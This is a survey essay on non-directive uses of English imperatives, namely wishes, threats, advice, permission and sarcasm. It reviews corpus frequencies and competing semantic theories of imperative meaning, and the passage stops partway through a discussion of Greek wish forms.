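# Imperatives that are not orders: wishes, threats, advice, permission and sarcastic commands

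## Imperative form and what speakers do with it

An imperative is a type of sentence, such as "Close the door", whose best-known job is to tell someone to do something. English speakers form it with a bare verb and usually leave out the subject. They also use imperatives when they want nothing done at all, or when they want the reverse of what the words name. Linguists and philosophers have long argued about how one grammatical form can serve so many ends. Five examples give an idea of the range:

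- "Stand at attention!" (an officer to a soldier)
- "Get well soon." (a visitor to a patient)
- "Come closer and I'll shoot." (a man with a gun to someone walking towards him)
- "Have a cookie." (a host to a guest)
- "Go ahead, delete everything." (an angry manager to an assistant who has just wiped the wrong folder)

Each example has a bare verb with no tense and an unspoken "you". The third adds a statement after "and", but its first half is an ordinary imperative. The hearers should respond differently, though. The soldier should stand at attention, while the patient can't recover on demand and need not try. The person facing the gun should stay put, the guest can do as she likes, and the assistant should stop touching the files.

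### Form, content and force

Linguists identify imperatives by their form, which varies between languages. Japanese speakers add a suffix to the verb, Korean speakers put a marker at the end of the clause, and German speakers inflect the verb and move it to the front (Kaufmann, *Imperative clauses*). Kaufmann also warns that people in other fields, including philosophers of action and artificial intelligence researchers, often call any expression that carries a command an "imperative". The linguists' sense is the useful one here because orders do not always take the imperative form. Jary and Kissine (2016), in *When terminology matters*, give the example "Tomorrow you are going to London", which is grammatically a statement but is a direct order when the right person says it.

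Speakers can also do several things with one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* has the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. These uses differ in illocutionary force, a term the philosopher J. L. Austin introduced for what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering, wishing, permitting or warning.

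*A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975) represents a speech act as F(p), a force F applied to a content p. The content of an imperative is what would have to come about for someone to fulfil it, so the content of "Leave!" is that the hearer leaves. A speaker can attach other forces to the same content, for instance by predicting "You will leave" or asking "Will you leave?"

Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to show how force and content fit together. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But suppose the man had bought pork chops and one of the lists said "bacon". If it was the detective's list, he could fix the mistake by changing the word. If it was the shopper's, changing the word wouldn't fix the mistake, because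 his purchases were supposed to match the list. Orders and requests are like the shopper's list and statements are like the detective's, which is one way to explain why nobody answers "Close the door" with "That's false".

The force of an imperative also depends on who says it to whom, even when the verb and word order stay the same. Searle notes that when a general asks a private to clean up the room, it is in all likelihood an order, but when the private asks the general, it is at most a request or a suggestion.

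Early speech-act theorists tried to tie the form of a sentence closely to its force. According to Wilson and Sperber (2012), in *Mood and the analysis of non-declarative sentences*, they took the meaning of a sentence to be the range of speech acts a speaker could perform with it, and they linked imperatives to requests for action. Context then only had to pick one act from the range. "Get well soon" is one of many imperatives that are awkward for this view.

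### Four groups of uses

Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives* (2012), give the clearest map of the awkward cases. They begin with a plain directive, a speech act that tries to get the hearer to do something, and take it apart. A speaker who says "Leave!" does three things:

1. expresses a content, that the hearer leaves;
2. conveys that the speaker wants this to happen;
3. gives the hearer a push towards making it happen.

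The three parts do not include obligation. Orders do create obligations, but Condoravdi and Lauer attribute this to the speaker's authority over the hearer, which comes from outside language. A plea has the same three parts, but the hearer is free to refuse.

They then sort the uses of imperatives by which parts are present.

| Group | Example | Content | Speaker wants it | Push to the hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
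| Directives: orders, requests, warnings, pleas, some advice | "Hand me the salt, please." | yes | yes | yes |
| Wishes and curses | "Get well soon!" | yes | yes | no |
| Permissions, offers and invitations | "Okay, go out and play." | yes | no, the speaker just doesn't mind | no, the pull comes from what the hearer may already want |
| Disinterested advice | "Take the train that leaves from over there." | yes | not necessarily | doubtful, the motive is the hearer's own earlier goal |

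Wishes do not require a hearer. People say "Please, don't rain!" to the sky, and someone on the way to a blind date may mutter "Be blond!" to a person who is not there. With most advice, the speaker has an interest in the outcome. When a doctor says "Take these pills for a week", doctor and patient share the goal of getting the patient well, so Condoravdi and Lauer count it as a directive. In their example of disinterested advice, a stranger in Palo Alto asks the way to San Francisco, and someone with no stake in whether he gets there tells him to take the train.

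How people report these utterances afterwards is part of the evidence that they are different acts, not just kinds of ordering. "He ordered me to stand at attention" is a fair report of the officer's command, but the natural reports of the others are "He wished me to get well soon" and "He offered me a cookie". The same test shows that the range has limits, since speakers never use imperatives to assert or promise that their contents are true. Nobody can report "Be at the airport at noon!" as a promise that the hearer would be at the airport, or "Stay out of trouble!" as a claim that the hearer stays out of trouble.

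Content is the only one of the three parts that clearly runs through all four groups. Kaufmann gets a similar result from a more detailed breakdown. On her account, someone who orders "Close the door!" wants the door closed, thinks the hearer can close it, thinks the hearer might not have done so unprompted, and expects the hearer to try. She finds an imperative that lacks each of these attitudes. Someone giving directions to Harlem can say "Take the A-train" without wanting the hearer to take it. Someone who hears a crash and says "Please don't have broken another vase" lacks the other three attitudes, since the vase is already either broken or intact. Rival theories of imperative meaning differ on whether some weaker attitude is still common to every use.

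Speakers seem to express wishes and give advice directly with the imperative, rather than by giving an order. An order can be used to do something else. In one of Kaufmann's examples, a child asks for chocolate and the parent replies "Finish your pasta". We can naturally say that the parent denied the request by ordering the child to finish the pasta. But similar reports of advice and wishes sound wrong, as in "She advised him to take the A-train by ordering him to do so" and "She expressed a wish for him to be in that room by ordering him to be there". If speakers advised and wished by giving orders, these reports should sound fine. This test relies on intuitions about a few sentences, but the intuitions are strong.

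Two of the five opening examples, the threat and the sarcastic command, are missing from the table. In all four of Condoravdi and Lauer's groups, the speaker either favours the content or at least tolerates it. But the man with the gun does not want anyone to come closer, and the angry manager does not want the files gone. Threats and sarcastic commands are therefore more extreme than anything in those groups.

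The term "directive" also fits permission and advice only loosely, as Searle acknowledged. He defined directives as attempts, modest or fierce, to get the hearer to do something, and he listed inviting, permitting and advising among them. But he conceded that permitting someone to act is, strictly speaking, "removing antecedently existing restrictions" rather than trying to get them to act. Advising may be no more than telling people a fact, as when a railway advises passengers that their train will be late. Kaufmann notes that Searle's later work with Daniel Vanderveken went further and grouped neutral advice with assertions.

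Jary and Kissine prefer a looser definition, under which an utterance is a directive if it gives the hearer a reason to act and everyone in the conversation can see that it does, whatever the speaker wants. This definition includes advice and permission. They prefer it because speakers of the great majority of languages use the same form for orders, advice, warnings and permission, so a definition that separated these would make languages harder to compare. Good wishes still fall outside the definition. Their use of the form is less consistent across languages, and it varies even within English, where "Get well soon" works as a wish but "Win the lottery" does not.

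"Non-directive" can have a narrow or a wide sense. The narrow sense excludes everything Searle lists as a directive, leaving only such uses as wishes, curses, threats and sarcasm. The wide sense adds permissions, offers and disinterested advice. From here on, this report uses the wide sense, in which an imperative is non-directive if the speaker is not trying to get the hearer to do the named thing for the speaker's sake. Advice is a borderline case because advisers vary so much in how far they care about the result.

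### How hearers get past the words

The groups sort the uses but do not explain how the assistant gets from "Go ahead, delete everything" to "stop". The usual starting point is the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation normally expect one another to say what suits its purpose at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle and put more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings:

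- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what you think is true and have good grounds for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers use this expectation to work out things the speaker has not said. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that she thinks it may well be open. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

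Some implicatures arise when a speaker *flouts* a maxim, breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice. The hearer still assumes the speaker is cooperating, and so looks for another meaning. A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly may mislead the hearer instead. Grice imagines a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his regular attendance. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy. Irony works the same way in Grice's account. A man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They can see that he doesn't believe it, so they take him to mean the opposite.

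The same reasoning applies to the angry manager. She does not want everything deleted, and she knows that her assistant can see this. She is still trying to communicate, so she must mean something else, probably that he has been careless and should stop.

One difficulty with this sketch is that Grice's irony example depends on the maxim against saying what one believes to be false, and an imperative is neither true nor false. It is therefore unclear what the manager has flouted. Grice wrote his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and said that they needed widening to cover influencing what other people do, but he did not widen them in that paper. When he wanted to discuss a line of Blake's that begins "Never seek to tell thy love", he first rewrote it as a statement to avoid "the complications introduced by the presence of the imperative mood". Later theories of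 irony have had to account for imperatives.

The other framework common in this literature is Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, present it as a development of Grice's idea that to communicate is to express intentions and have others recognise them. They replace his list of maxims with one principle. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, argue that speakers claim their hearers' attention and so imply that the message is relevant enough to deserve it. An utterance is more relevant the more a hearer can learn or conclude from it, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. The hearer therefore looks for an interpretation that is worth the effort. In *Mood and the Analysis of Imperative Sentences*, Jary and Kissine take Wilson and Sperber's account to mean that interpreting an imperative includes working out whether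 the speaker or someone else would find its content desirable.

Neither framework gives a procedure for working out exactly what a speaker implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on implicature lists standard complaints against theories of this kind, including that they predict implicatures that do not arise and often fail to single out one interpretation. Grice accepted a version of the second complaint, but thought it reflected how people talk, since what they imply is often indefinite. The manager might mean "stop", "you've been careless" or "I give up", and she might not be able to say which.

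### How often speakers use each kind

Theorists choose interesting examples, such as imperatives addressed to the weather, and these can give a misleading impression of how people usually use the form. In *A three-fold approach to the imperative in English and Dutch*, Van Olmen (2019) counted British speakers' uses of the imperative in the dialogues of the British part of the International Corpus of English, which total 355,510 words. A little over half of this material is private talk, mostly face to face with some telephone calls. The rest is lessons, broadcast discussions and interviews, parliamentary debates and business transactions.

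His searches found 846 candidates. He removed 138 that have become fixed expressions, such as "look" in "Look, I'm not that much of a banana bread eater" and "mind you" as an aside. That left 708 imperatives, or about 20 in every 10,000 words. They were more than twice as frequent in private dialogue as in public dialogue, and the parliamentary debates had none.

The categories come from Bernard De Clerck's earlier study of the same corpus. Van Olmen divided the English data among students on a doctoral course at Lancaster University, assigning two students to each portion. They classified the imperatives separately at home, then compared answers in class and discussed disagreements with Van Olmen.

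| What the speaker was doing | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, requests, pleas | 240 | 33.9% |
| Advice, suggestions, warnings | 226 | 31.9% |
| Offers, invitations, permissions | 41 | 5.8% |
| Expressive uses: apologies, reassurance, wonder | 78 | 11.0% |
| Wishes and curses | 3 | 0.4% |
| Non-directive in Van Olmen's narrow sense | 2 | 0.3% |
| Ambiguous between categories | 92 | 13.0% |
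| Too little context to tell | 26 | 3.7% |

Only a third of these imperatives are orders or requests, the kind that comes first to mind. Van Olmen includes a speaker's attempts to hold the floor in that third, which presumably takes in most of the 19 cases of "hang on". Without them, advice would be slightly more common than orders and requests. The verbs show a similar pattern. Those that English speakers most favour in the imperative, relative to how often they use them elsewhere, include "hang" (on), "worry" (as in "don't worry"), "try", "tell" and "excuse". "Pass", as in the textbook example "pass me the salt", is not in the top twenty.

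How common non-directive uses are depends almost entirely on the definition. Van Olmen's own non-directive category covers imperatives that call for nothing and are often part of an assertion. His example is a speaker describing himself: "don't tell me what to do because I'll do the complete opposite". Together with the wishes and curses, this category comes to five cases out of 708. If offers, permissions, expressive uses and everything in the advice row count as well, the total is 350, just under half. The wide sense adopted above would give a total between these two, nearer the higher one, but the table doesn't give an exact figure because the advice row mixes warnings and friendly counsel with directions of the Palo Alto kind.

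The 13.0% in the ambiguous row also needs careful reading, because it includes both imperatives with two functions and cases the coders disagreed about. A student union officer who tells two visitors to come back if they have more questions is both inviting and advising them. But when the two student coders could not agree on a label, they often settled on "ambiguous" after discussion. Van Olmen does not report how often they agreed before discussion. The proportions also differ between languages. In his smaller Dutch sample of 217 imperatives, orders, requests and pleas made up 42.4%, and advice, suggestions and warnings 25.3%.

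Sarcasm was not one of the categories, so the table has no figure for it, but a separate exercise did cover it. Van Olmen and the students scored 150 of the English imperatives on scales devised by the linguist Hidemitsu Takahashi. One scale measures how much the speaker wants what the imperative describes to happen, from +2 down to −2. Ironic uses like "Tell me about it!" score −1, and threats like "Scream and I'll kill you" score −2. The average was between +0.81 and +1.43, depending on how generously the coders scored the unclear cases. Van Olmen concludes from averages like these, and the spread around them, that people rarely use imperatives non-literally. He is probably right about casual British conversation, but an average can hide rare cases. Ten sarcastic commands among the 150, scored −1 where a sincere one would have got +1, would lower it by only 0.13. He does not report how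 many scored below zero.

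## Theories of a single meaning behind all the uses

Most linguists look for a single meaning of the imperative that is loose enough to cover wishes and permissions but still rules out promises and assertions. They prefer this to a list of separate meanings, such as ordering, requesting, advising, permitting and wishing, because, as Kaufmann points out, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if one language after another attached the same set of separate meanings to one form. A list also doesn't explain why people can use imperatives to wish and permit but never to promise or assert.

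An order is too specific to be the single meaning behind every use of the imperative. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1970 that "Open the door" means the same as "I command you to open the door". Charlow replies in *The Meaning of Imperatives* that no single verb could replace "command" and suit an order, an offer of fruit and a get-well wish. According to *Force and Choice*, theorists now generally agree that force belongs to utterances and not to sentences, so an order and a permission in the same words can have the same content.

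The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou call theories of the imperative "package deals" (quoted in Kaufmann 2022). Each theory combines a claim about what the sentence stands for with a claim about what changes in a conversation when someone says it. Each can be tested on "Take the train", said by the passer-by in the Palo Alto example, who is giving a stranger directions to San Francisco, and by a sergeant to a private.

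### What a theory has to explain

The linguist Paul Portner noticed that contradictory imperatives sound like a change of mind. If a parent says "Stay inside all day!" and then suggests that the child go out and play, the child will think the parent has relented. Condoravdi and Lauer observe that the same thing happens with wishes, which is more surprising because people often want incompatible things. Someone can sensibly say that she wants rain because it would cancel a picnic and also wants dry weather because she'd like to go hiking. But if she says "Please rain, so they cancel the picnic! Please don't rain, so I can go hiking!", she seems to be wavering.

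Imperatives also carry endorsement, the implication that the speaker favours the content or at least does not oppose it. In another of Condoravdi and Lauer's examples, someone asks a stranger how to get into a building. The stranger can answer "Officially, you are not allowed to, but just go through this door", or say that this door is the only way in but that he doesn't want anyone to use it. But he can't say "I don't want you to, but just go through this door". He has no evident stake in the matter, so the hearer has no reason to guess that he wants her to go in. Condoravdi and Lauer conclude that the clash comes from the imperative itself.

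Kaufmann notes that some speakers hear no clash with "but I don't want you to" when they take "want" to mean a mere inclination. She finds a clearer contrast with "but on no account would I want you to do this", which sounds wrong after "Read that book" but fine after "According to the guidelines you should read that book".

An imperative also cannot be called a lie. If a patient says "I want you to give me an aspirin", a suspicious nurse can answer "No, you don't, you're lying". The same answer to "Give me an aspirin!" makes no sense. Condoravdi and Lauer call this automatic sincerity. People can still deceive each other with imperatives. For example, a man can deliberately send a pursuer the wrong way by saying "Take the southbound train!" Kaufmann counts this as an insincere imperative. Condoravdi and Lauer reply that the falsehood is in the man's implication that the southbound train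 goes where the pursuer wants to go.

Finally, a theory has to explain why the speaker of an imperative is expected to do little to bring about the result. A speaker can say "Be at the airport at noon!" and offer the hearer a lift. But nobody would say "Be in the conference room in three minutes!" just to make the hearer sit still while the speaker carries them there.

### Adding to the hearer's to-do list

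Portner assumes that people in a conversation keep shared records of what everyone takes for granted, which questions are open, and what each person is to do. Statements add to the first record, which linguists call the common ground. Questions add to the stack of open questions, and imperatives add to the hearer's to-do list.

In Portner's theory, the kind of thing a sentence stands for determines which record it suits. "You are taking the train" expresses a proposition, which is true or false and can join the common ground. "Take the train" expresses only the property of taking the train, which is restricted to apply only to the hearer. A property on its own is neither true nor false, so the speaker has not asserted anything.

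The sergeant and the passer-by both add "take the train" to the hearer's list. Portner distinguishes the two cases by dividing the list into sections, such as one for duties and one for the hearer's own goals. Everyone in the conversation judges the hearer rational and cooperative to the extent that he tends to do as much on the list as possible.

This works well for the private, but Condoravdi and Lauer object that Portner's rule treats all the sections alike, so a guest who hears "Have a drink!" would be committed to drinking. A defender could say that an imperative only proposes an addition to the list, which the guest may decline. Condoravdi and Lauer answer that someone can accept advice without being committed to acting on it. They also object that Portner explains contradictory imperatives by requiring a to-do list to be consistent, when nothing about the purpose of such a list makes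 this necessary. And because the theory leaves out the speaker's attitude, it doesn't rule out "I don't want you to".

Conditional imperatives raise a different problem. Charlow considers someone who says "Don't rob me" and then "If you rob me, don't hurt me". If the second sentence just told the hearer not to both rob and hurt the speaker, it would add nothing, because anyone who obeys the first already does that. But it clearly does add something. Von Fintel (2016), in *How to do conditional things with words*, solves this by making each entry on the to-do list a pair of a trigger and a property. "If it's late, take the train" adds taking the train with lateness as its trigger, and the hearer need only act if the trigger is true. A plain "Take the train" has a trigger that is always true.

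### A hidden "must"

Kaufmann assigns the imperative much more meaning. In her view, it contains an unpronounced word that works like "must" or "should", so "Take the train" means something close to "You must take the train".

She relies on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's analysis of such words. "Must" can express a law, a piece of advice or a personal demand, and Kratzer explains this by having context supply two things:

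- The **modal base** is the set of facts to hold fixed. These leave a range of possible ways for things to go.
- The **ordering source** is a set of rules, goals or wishes that ranks those possibilities from better to worse.

"You must take the train" is true if the hearer takes the train in all of the best possibilities. For the stranger in Palo Alto, the fixed facts might include where he is, the timetable and his lack of a car, and the possibilities are ranked by how well they serve his goal of getting to San Francisco. For the private, the fixed facts may be much the same, but the possibilities are ranked by how well they fit the sergeant's orders.

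The hidden "must" accounts for much of the variety among imperatives. "Take the train" is advice when the ordering source is the hearer's goals, and an imperative can express a wish when it is the speaker's wishes. The hidden "must" also explains why an imperative can answer a question such as "How do I get to San Francisco?"

Unlike an imperative, an ordinary "must" can report an existing rule. A babysitter who says "You must be in bed by eight" may only be reporting the parents' rule, whereas a parent who says it can be laying the rule down. Kaufmann blocks the reporting use for imperatives by adding conditions on when a speaker can use one. The speaker has to count as an authority on both the facts and the ranking, and it must be open whether the content will come about. The ranking has to concern rules, goals or wishes, and everyone has to accept it as a basis for choosing what to do.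 When these conditions hold, the speaker settles what the hearer is to do. Kaufmann makes a separate allowance for wishes about matters already settled.

There is good evidence that imperatives and "must" behave alike. Charlow points out that "Take the day off, although of course you may come in" sounds odd even when the boss is only giving permission. A hidden "must" would explain this, since "You must take the day off" contradicts "You may come in". But he warns that such evidence proves less than it seems to. One could similarly argue that the question "Did Bobby eat his vegetables?" means that Bobby might have eaten them, which almost no linguist believes.

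Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, lists several ways in which imperatives behave differently from sentences with "must" or "have to". "Unfortunately, you must go to bed" is fine, but "Unfortunately, go to bed" is not. People can say "If you have to eat your vegetables", but not "If eat your vegetables". And a bystander can object to "Take the A-train" with "No, take the M4 bus", but not with "That's false!" Kaufmann answers the last point by saying that "That's false" is a test for assertions, so an imperative could express something true or false without being a suitable target for the reply. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain the problem with "unfortunately", which people do use with other sentences that perform an act by being said, such as "Unfortunately, I now pronounce you man and wife".

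The flexible ranking also causes problems. Condoravdi and Lauer note that a speaker's rules and wishes can conflict, so the theory wrongly predicts that an order and a wish with contradictory contents can be used together naturally. If the speaker's own plans could supply the ranking, "Be at the airport at noon!" could even serve as a promise to get the hearer there. Treating the speaker as an authority explains why nobody can call an imperative mistaken, but it doesn't explain why nobody can call one a lie, since authorities can lie.

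### A preference the speaker is bound to act on

Condoravdi and Lauer base their own theory on what the speaker wants, in a special sense. A person's desires, duties and habits often conflict, so to act at all, the person has to combine them into one ranking, which they call the person's effective preferences. Things that cannot all come true must not all have the same rank, so the items at the top must be compatible.

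The theory needs two pieces of notation. EP(A, p) means that p is among the top items in A's effective preferences. PEP(A, p) means that A is publicly committed to acting as though this were so. Someone who utters an imperative with content p thereby makes this true:

**PEP(speaker, p)**

As a side condition, the speaker must think it possible and desirable that, after the utterance, p can come about without further action that only the speaker could supply. Condoravdi and Lauer state this condition informally because they have no ready way to define a "necessary" action. The condition rules out promises, because a promise commits the speaker to further action. It allows cases where the speaker could help but doesn't have to, such as by giving a lift to the airport. It also allows "Rise from the dead, Lazarus!" when the speaker has the power to raise the dead and has nothing more to do after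 saying it.

The formula contains nothing about orders, so an order must result from the formula and the situation together. Let p stand for the private taking the train.

1. By saying "Take the train", the sergeant makes PEP(sergeant, p) true.
2. The private assumes that the sergeant would not commit himself to a preference he didn't have. So EP(sergeant, p) is true as well.
3. Both men take it for granted that the sergeant will not bring p about himself, for example by carrying the private on board.
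4. The sergeant believes that p will then come about only if the private decides on it, since people do not usually take trains by accident.
5. To get what he prefers, the sergeant therefore has to prefer that the private adopt p as a preference of his own: EP(sergeant, EP(private, p)).
6. The private can follow this reasoning, and he concludes that the sergeant meant him to. The utterance is an attempt to get him to act, which makes it a directive.
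7. The private has a duty to comply when the sergeant makes such an attempt. The directive is therefore an order, and he is now obliged to take the train.

Only the formula and the side condition are part of the imperative's linguistic meaning. Without the sergeant's authority, steps 1 to 6 would produce a request or a plea. If nothing depended on the private's decision, there would be no pressure to act, which is how Condoravdi and Lauer explain wishes.

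The theory also accounts well for the evidence. A speaker who utters two contradictory imperatives can't have both contents at the top of one consistent ranking, so the later one must replace or limit the earlier one. Adding "I don't want you to" to an imperative clashes with the preference the speaker has just publicly taken on. And because the speaker creates the commitment by speaking, no one can call the imperative a lie.

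The passer-by's case is harder to explain because he has no stake in the stranger's journey. Condoravdi and Lauer have to add the assumption that people adopt one another's goals when they have no objection, and Kaufmann counts this against their theory.

### Giving the imperative less meaning

Wilson and Sperber avoid the passer-by problem by leaving open whose preference matters. As Jary and Kissine explain the theory, a speaker who says "Take the train" presents the hearer's taking the train as achievable and as desirable to someone, and the hearer works out who that is. The stranger will conclude that the passer-by means it is desirable to the stranger, while the private will conclude that the sergeant means what he orders is desirable to the sergeant. The theory easily covers advice and permission. It also covers "Please don't rain", because it doesn't need a hearer who can act.

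Jary and Kissine object that the theory does not explain why people can't use "Take the train" to claim that taking the train is achievable and desirable. They also find that it allows too many wishes. "Win the lottery" would work as one, since winning is both possible and desirable. The theory also has trouble with the stranger at the door, because if his directions only need to be desirable to the hearer, he should be free to add that he doesn't want her to follow them.

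Jary and Kissine think the underlying mistake is to describe all thought in terms of beliefs, because a belief can lead to more beliefs but cannot by itself make anyone act. They ask the reader to imagine standing before a closed door, intending to open it, when an exact double appears alongside. Both people can believe that the door is closed, but they can't share one intention to open it, because each intention is fulfilled only if its owner opens the door. In their view, imperatives are specialised for thoughts that guide action. When a sergeant tells a private "Take the train", the private can form a thought that leads him to go to the station, whereas a bystander can only form the belief that the sergeant has told the private to go. On this account, imperatives never assert because assertion is a way of sharing a belief, and an action-guiding thought can't be shared. The only meaning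 Jary and Kissine assign to the imperative form itself is that its content is possible and not yet settled.

Von Fintel and Iatridou also propose a minimal meaning, but they keep Portner's to-do list. As von Fintel summarises, "Take the train" expresses a property, which the speaker puts forward as a possible addition to the hearer's list. The speaker's endorsement can vary in strength. Strong endorsement is the default, which fits the sergeant, but the passer-by can have a weaker attitude.

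They leave endorsement out of the imperative's meaning for three main reasons. One is acquiescence, as in "Sure, go ahead, open it! I don't mind". Another is indifference, as in "Go left, go right, I don't care". The third is the imperative-and-declarative sentence, such as "Ignore your homework and you will fail this class", which a teacher can say without wanting or requiring anyone to ignore their homework.

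But people can usually cancel a default. Condoravdi and Lauer argue that if endorsement came only from context, it should disappear when the speaker plainly doesn't share the hearer's goal. The stranger at the door should then be able to say "I don't want you to, but just go through this door", but he can't. So the minimal theory still has to explain why this default is so hard to cancel.

### Where each theory comes under strain

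Condoravdi, Jarvis and Jeong, in *Endorsement of inconsistent imperatives*, divide theories by whether they include endorsement in the meaning of the imperative. Strong theories include it, weak theories leave it out, and some recent theories make it depend on whether the speaker's voice falls at the end of the sentence. Contradictory orders support the strong theories, and indifference uses support the weak ones. Much of the disagreement is about which of these to treat as the normal case.

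| Theory | Uses it covers readily | Uses that strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Portner: the to-do list | orders | wishes with no hearer; offers and advice, which do not commit the hearer |
| Kaufmann: a hidden "must" | orders, advice | reluctant consent; indifference; imperative-and-declarative sentences |
| Condoravdi and Lauer: effective preference | orders, requests, wishes, reluctant consent | disinterested advice; indifference; imperative-and-declarative sentences |
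| Wilson and Sperber: achievable and desirable | advice, permission, wishes with no hearer | "Win the lottery", which it wrongly allows as a good wish |
| Von Fintel and Iatridou: a minimal meaning | acquiescence, indifference, imperative-and-declarative sentences | wishes with no hearer; advice from a speaker who cannot add "I don't want you to" |

In the strong theories, the ordinary meaning of an imperative includes endorsement, so their supporters have to treat the angry manager's "Go ahead, delete everything" as non-literal.

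### Plans and intentions

Several theorists have tried to keep the advantages of "must" without making an imperative true or false. Charlow suggests that an imperative's meaning is incomplete and becomes a statement about what the hearer must do only when someone supplies a plan. If the plan is to get to San Francisco, "Take the train" conveys that the stranger must take the train to get there. When no one supplies a plan, as when the sergeant speaks, the imperative is used to set or change the hearer's plans.

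Roberts combines Portner's theory with Kaufmann's. Like Portner, she holds that an imperative expresses a property of the hearer, which is why "That's false" is out of place as a reply. Like Kaufmann, she includes a hidden element that depends on a modal base and an ordering source, and that an "if" clause can restrict. Her hidden element concerns future courses of events in the relevant circumstances, whereas Kaufmann's means "must". The imperative describes what it would take for the hearer to carry out the direction. For "Take the train", this is roughly the property the stranger would have if he went on to take the train in the relevant circumstances.

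On her account, the sense that the hearer ought to do something comes from how people use imperatives. Speakers and hearers keep a shared record of one another's evident goals, plans and priorities, and a speaker who gives a direction proposes adding to it. Hearers also use the record to choose the right ordering source. The stranger's goal of reaching San Francisco is already on it, so he understands "Take the train" as naming a way to get there.

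According to *Directives and intentions* (2025), orders, permissions, advice and answers to questions all propose that the hearer publicly commit to doing something. Statements such as "You should take the train" can do this too. On this view, contradictory directives sound wrong because a rational person can't intend to do two incompatible things, so the theory needs no special rule to keep to-do lists consistent. But Condoravdi and Lauer's point about advice still applies, since the stranger may accept that the train is the best way to go and then decide to stay in Palo Alto. Two contradictory wishes about the rain also sound just as bad as two contradictory orders, although the wishes don't propose that anyone commit to anything.

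## Wishes and curses about things the hearer cannot control

A person who says "Please, don't rain!" isn't trying to get anyone to do anything. Such wishes are therefore hard to account for in any theory that explains imperatives by how they guide action. Kaufmann (2022) says in *Tracking presumed control* that they remain a problem for every existing theory.

Condoravdi and Lauer divide these imperatives into well-wishes ("Get well soon!"), curses ("Drop dead!"), wishes with no addressee ("Please, don't rain!") and wishes about someone absent, such as "Be blond!" muttered on the way to a blind date.

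A wish can be about something that is already a fact, such as the colour of the date's hair, as long as the speaker doesn't know it. Jary and Kissine give several more examples. A child on the way to apologise to the neighbours thinks "Please be out". A woman whose partner comes home on foot, looking sorry, says "Oh no! Don't have crashed the car again!", which would make little sense if she were standing in front of the wreck. An archaeologist about to unwrap a mummy, and whose theory depends on the dead king's age, says "Please, be born before 4000 BC!" The king's date of birth has been a fact for thousands of years, but nobody in the room knows it.

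### From a preference to a wish

In Condoravdi and Lauer's theory, an imperative commits the speaker to an effective preference. This does not automatically cover wishes. People act on their effective preferences, so announcing one normally puts pressure on anyone who could help.

On their account, desires are among the motives that go into an effective preference, so expressing the preference can reveal the desire behind it. The sergeant's "Take the train" put pressure on the private because only the private could decide to go. Nobody decides whether it rains, so "Please, don't rain!" conveys only the speaker's desire.

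This gives two conditions for a wish. The hearer must not control the outcome, and the outcome must not conflict with anything else at the top of the speaker's ranking. Suppose a gardener would like rain for her beans but would much rather have a dry day for hiking. She can truthfully say that she wants rain for the beans, but "Please rain!" would misrepresent what she wants on balance.

The second condition also explains why "Please rain!" followed by "Please don't rain!" sounds like a change of mind, since the two wishes can't both be at the top of one ranking. Statements about what someone wants don't clash in this way, because "want" can report a single motive. *Performing A Wish*, an earlier talk by Condoravdi and Lauer (2009), gives the example "John wants to live alone and he wants to move in with Mary", which describes a man who is torn.

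Curses fit the theory less well. Someone who shouts "Drop dead!" may for a moment want the hearer dead, but few would still want it after considering their other motives. If the theory is right, most curses must be exaggerations, or stock phrases that people don't mean literally.

### Who controls the outcome

Condoravdi and Lauer illustrate the first condition with a farewell in which "and" joins "Have a good trip" to "get a lot of work done on the train". The first half is a wish because whether the trip is good depends largely on delays, the weather and the other passengers. The second half sounds like an exhortation, even straight after a friendly wish, because the traveller can decide whether to work. They allow that the second half could be a wish too if her being able to work depended on something outside her control, such as whether she found a seat with a table.

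The switch between the two readings also counts against the linguist Chung-hye Han's proposal that good wishes are indirect orders. When a speaker makes an indirect request, the direct meaning is still available. Someone asked "Can you remember Mary's phone number?" can answer "Yes, I can" and then give the number. Jary and Kissine find nothing comparable with "Have a nice journey back". The hearer might have some control over the journey, for instance by not picking quarrels with fellow passengers. But once the sentence sounds like a request to behave, it no longer sounds like a good wish.

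The test is whether the speaker's words could influence someone who controls the outcome. In one of Kaufmann's examples, a person watches an anxious friend on a distant diving board and says "Please jump!!!!" The friend has complete control over whether she jumps, but she can't hear. Speakers can also playfully treat something the hearer can't control as a matter of obedience, as in the linguist Dwight Bolinger's example "Get well—that's an order!", which *GOOD WISH and PRIVATE WISH* (Nomura 2021) discusses.

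An imperative can't always express a wish, even when the hearer has no control over the outcome. Kaufmann imagines someone saying "Get tenure!" to a colleague who has already submitted her file, when neither of them can affect the decision. Both of Condoravdi and Lauer's conditions seem to hold, yet the sentence sounds like a command. "Win the lottery" raises the same difficulty, so their theory shares a problem with Wilson and Sperber's. Condoravdi and Lauer point out that Kaufmann's own theory, which relies on a hidden "must", also has this problem. If the speaker's desires can supply the ranking, an imperative should be able to express any wish.

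### Greek, and forms made for wishing

Speakers of Modern Greek can't use the imperative for wishes. To wish someone a good time, they say "Na ta perasis omorfa!", with the particle *na* and a subjunctive verb. Oikonomou, Tsakali and colleagues point out in *Temporal interpretation in directive speech acts* (2025) that Greek speakers can use either form for commands, requests, advice and permission.

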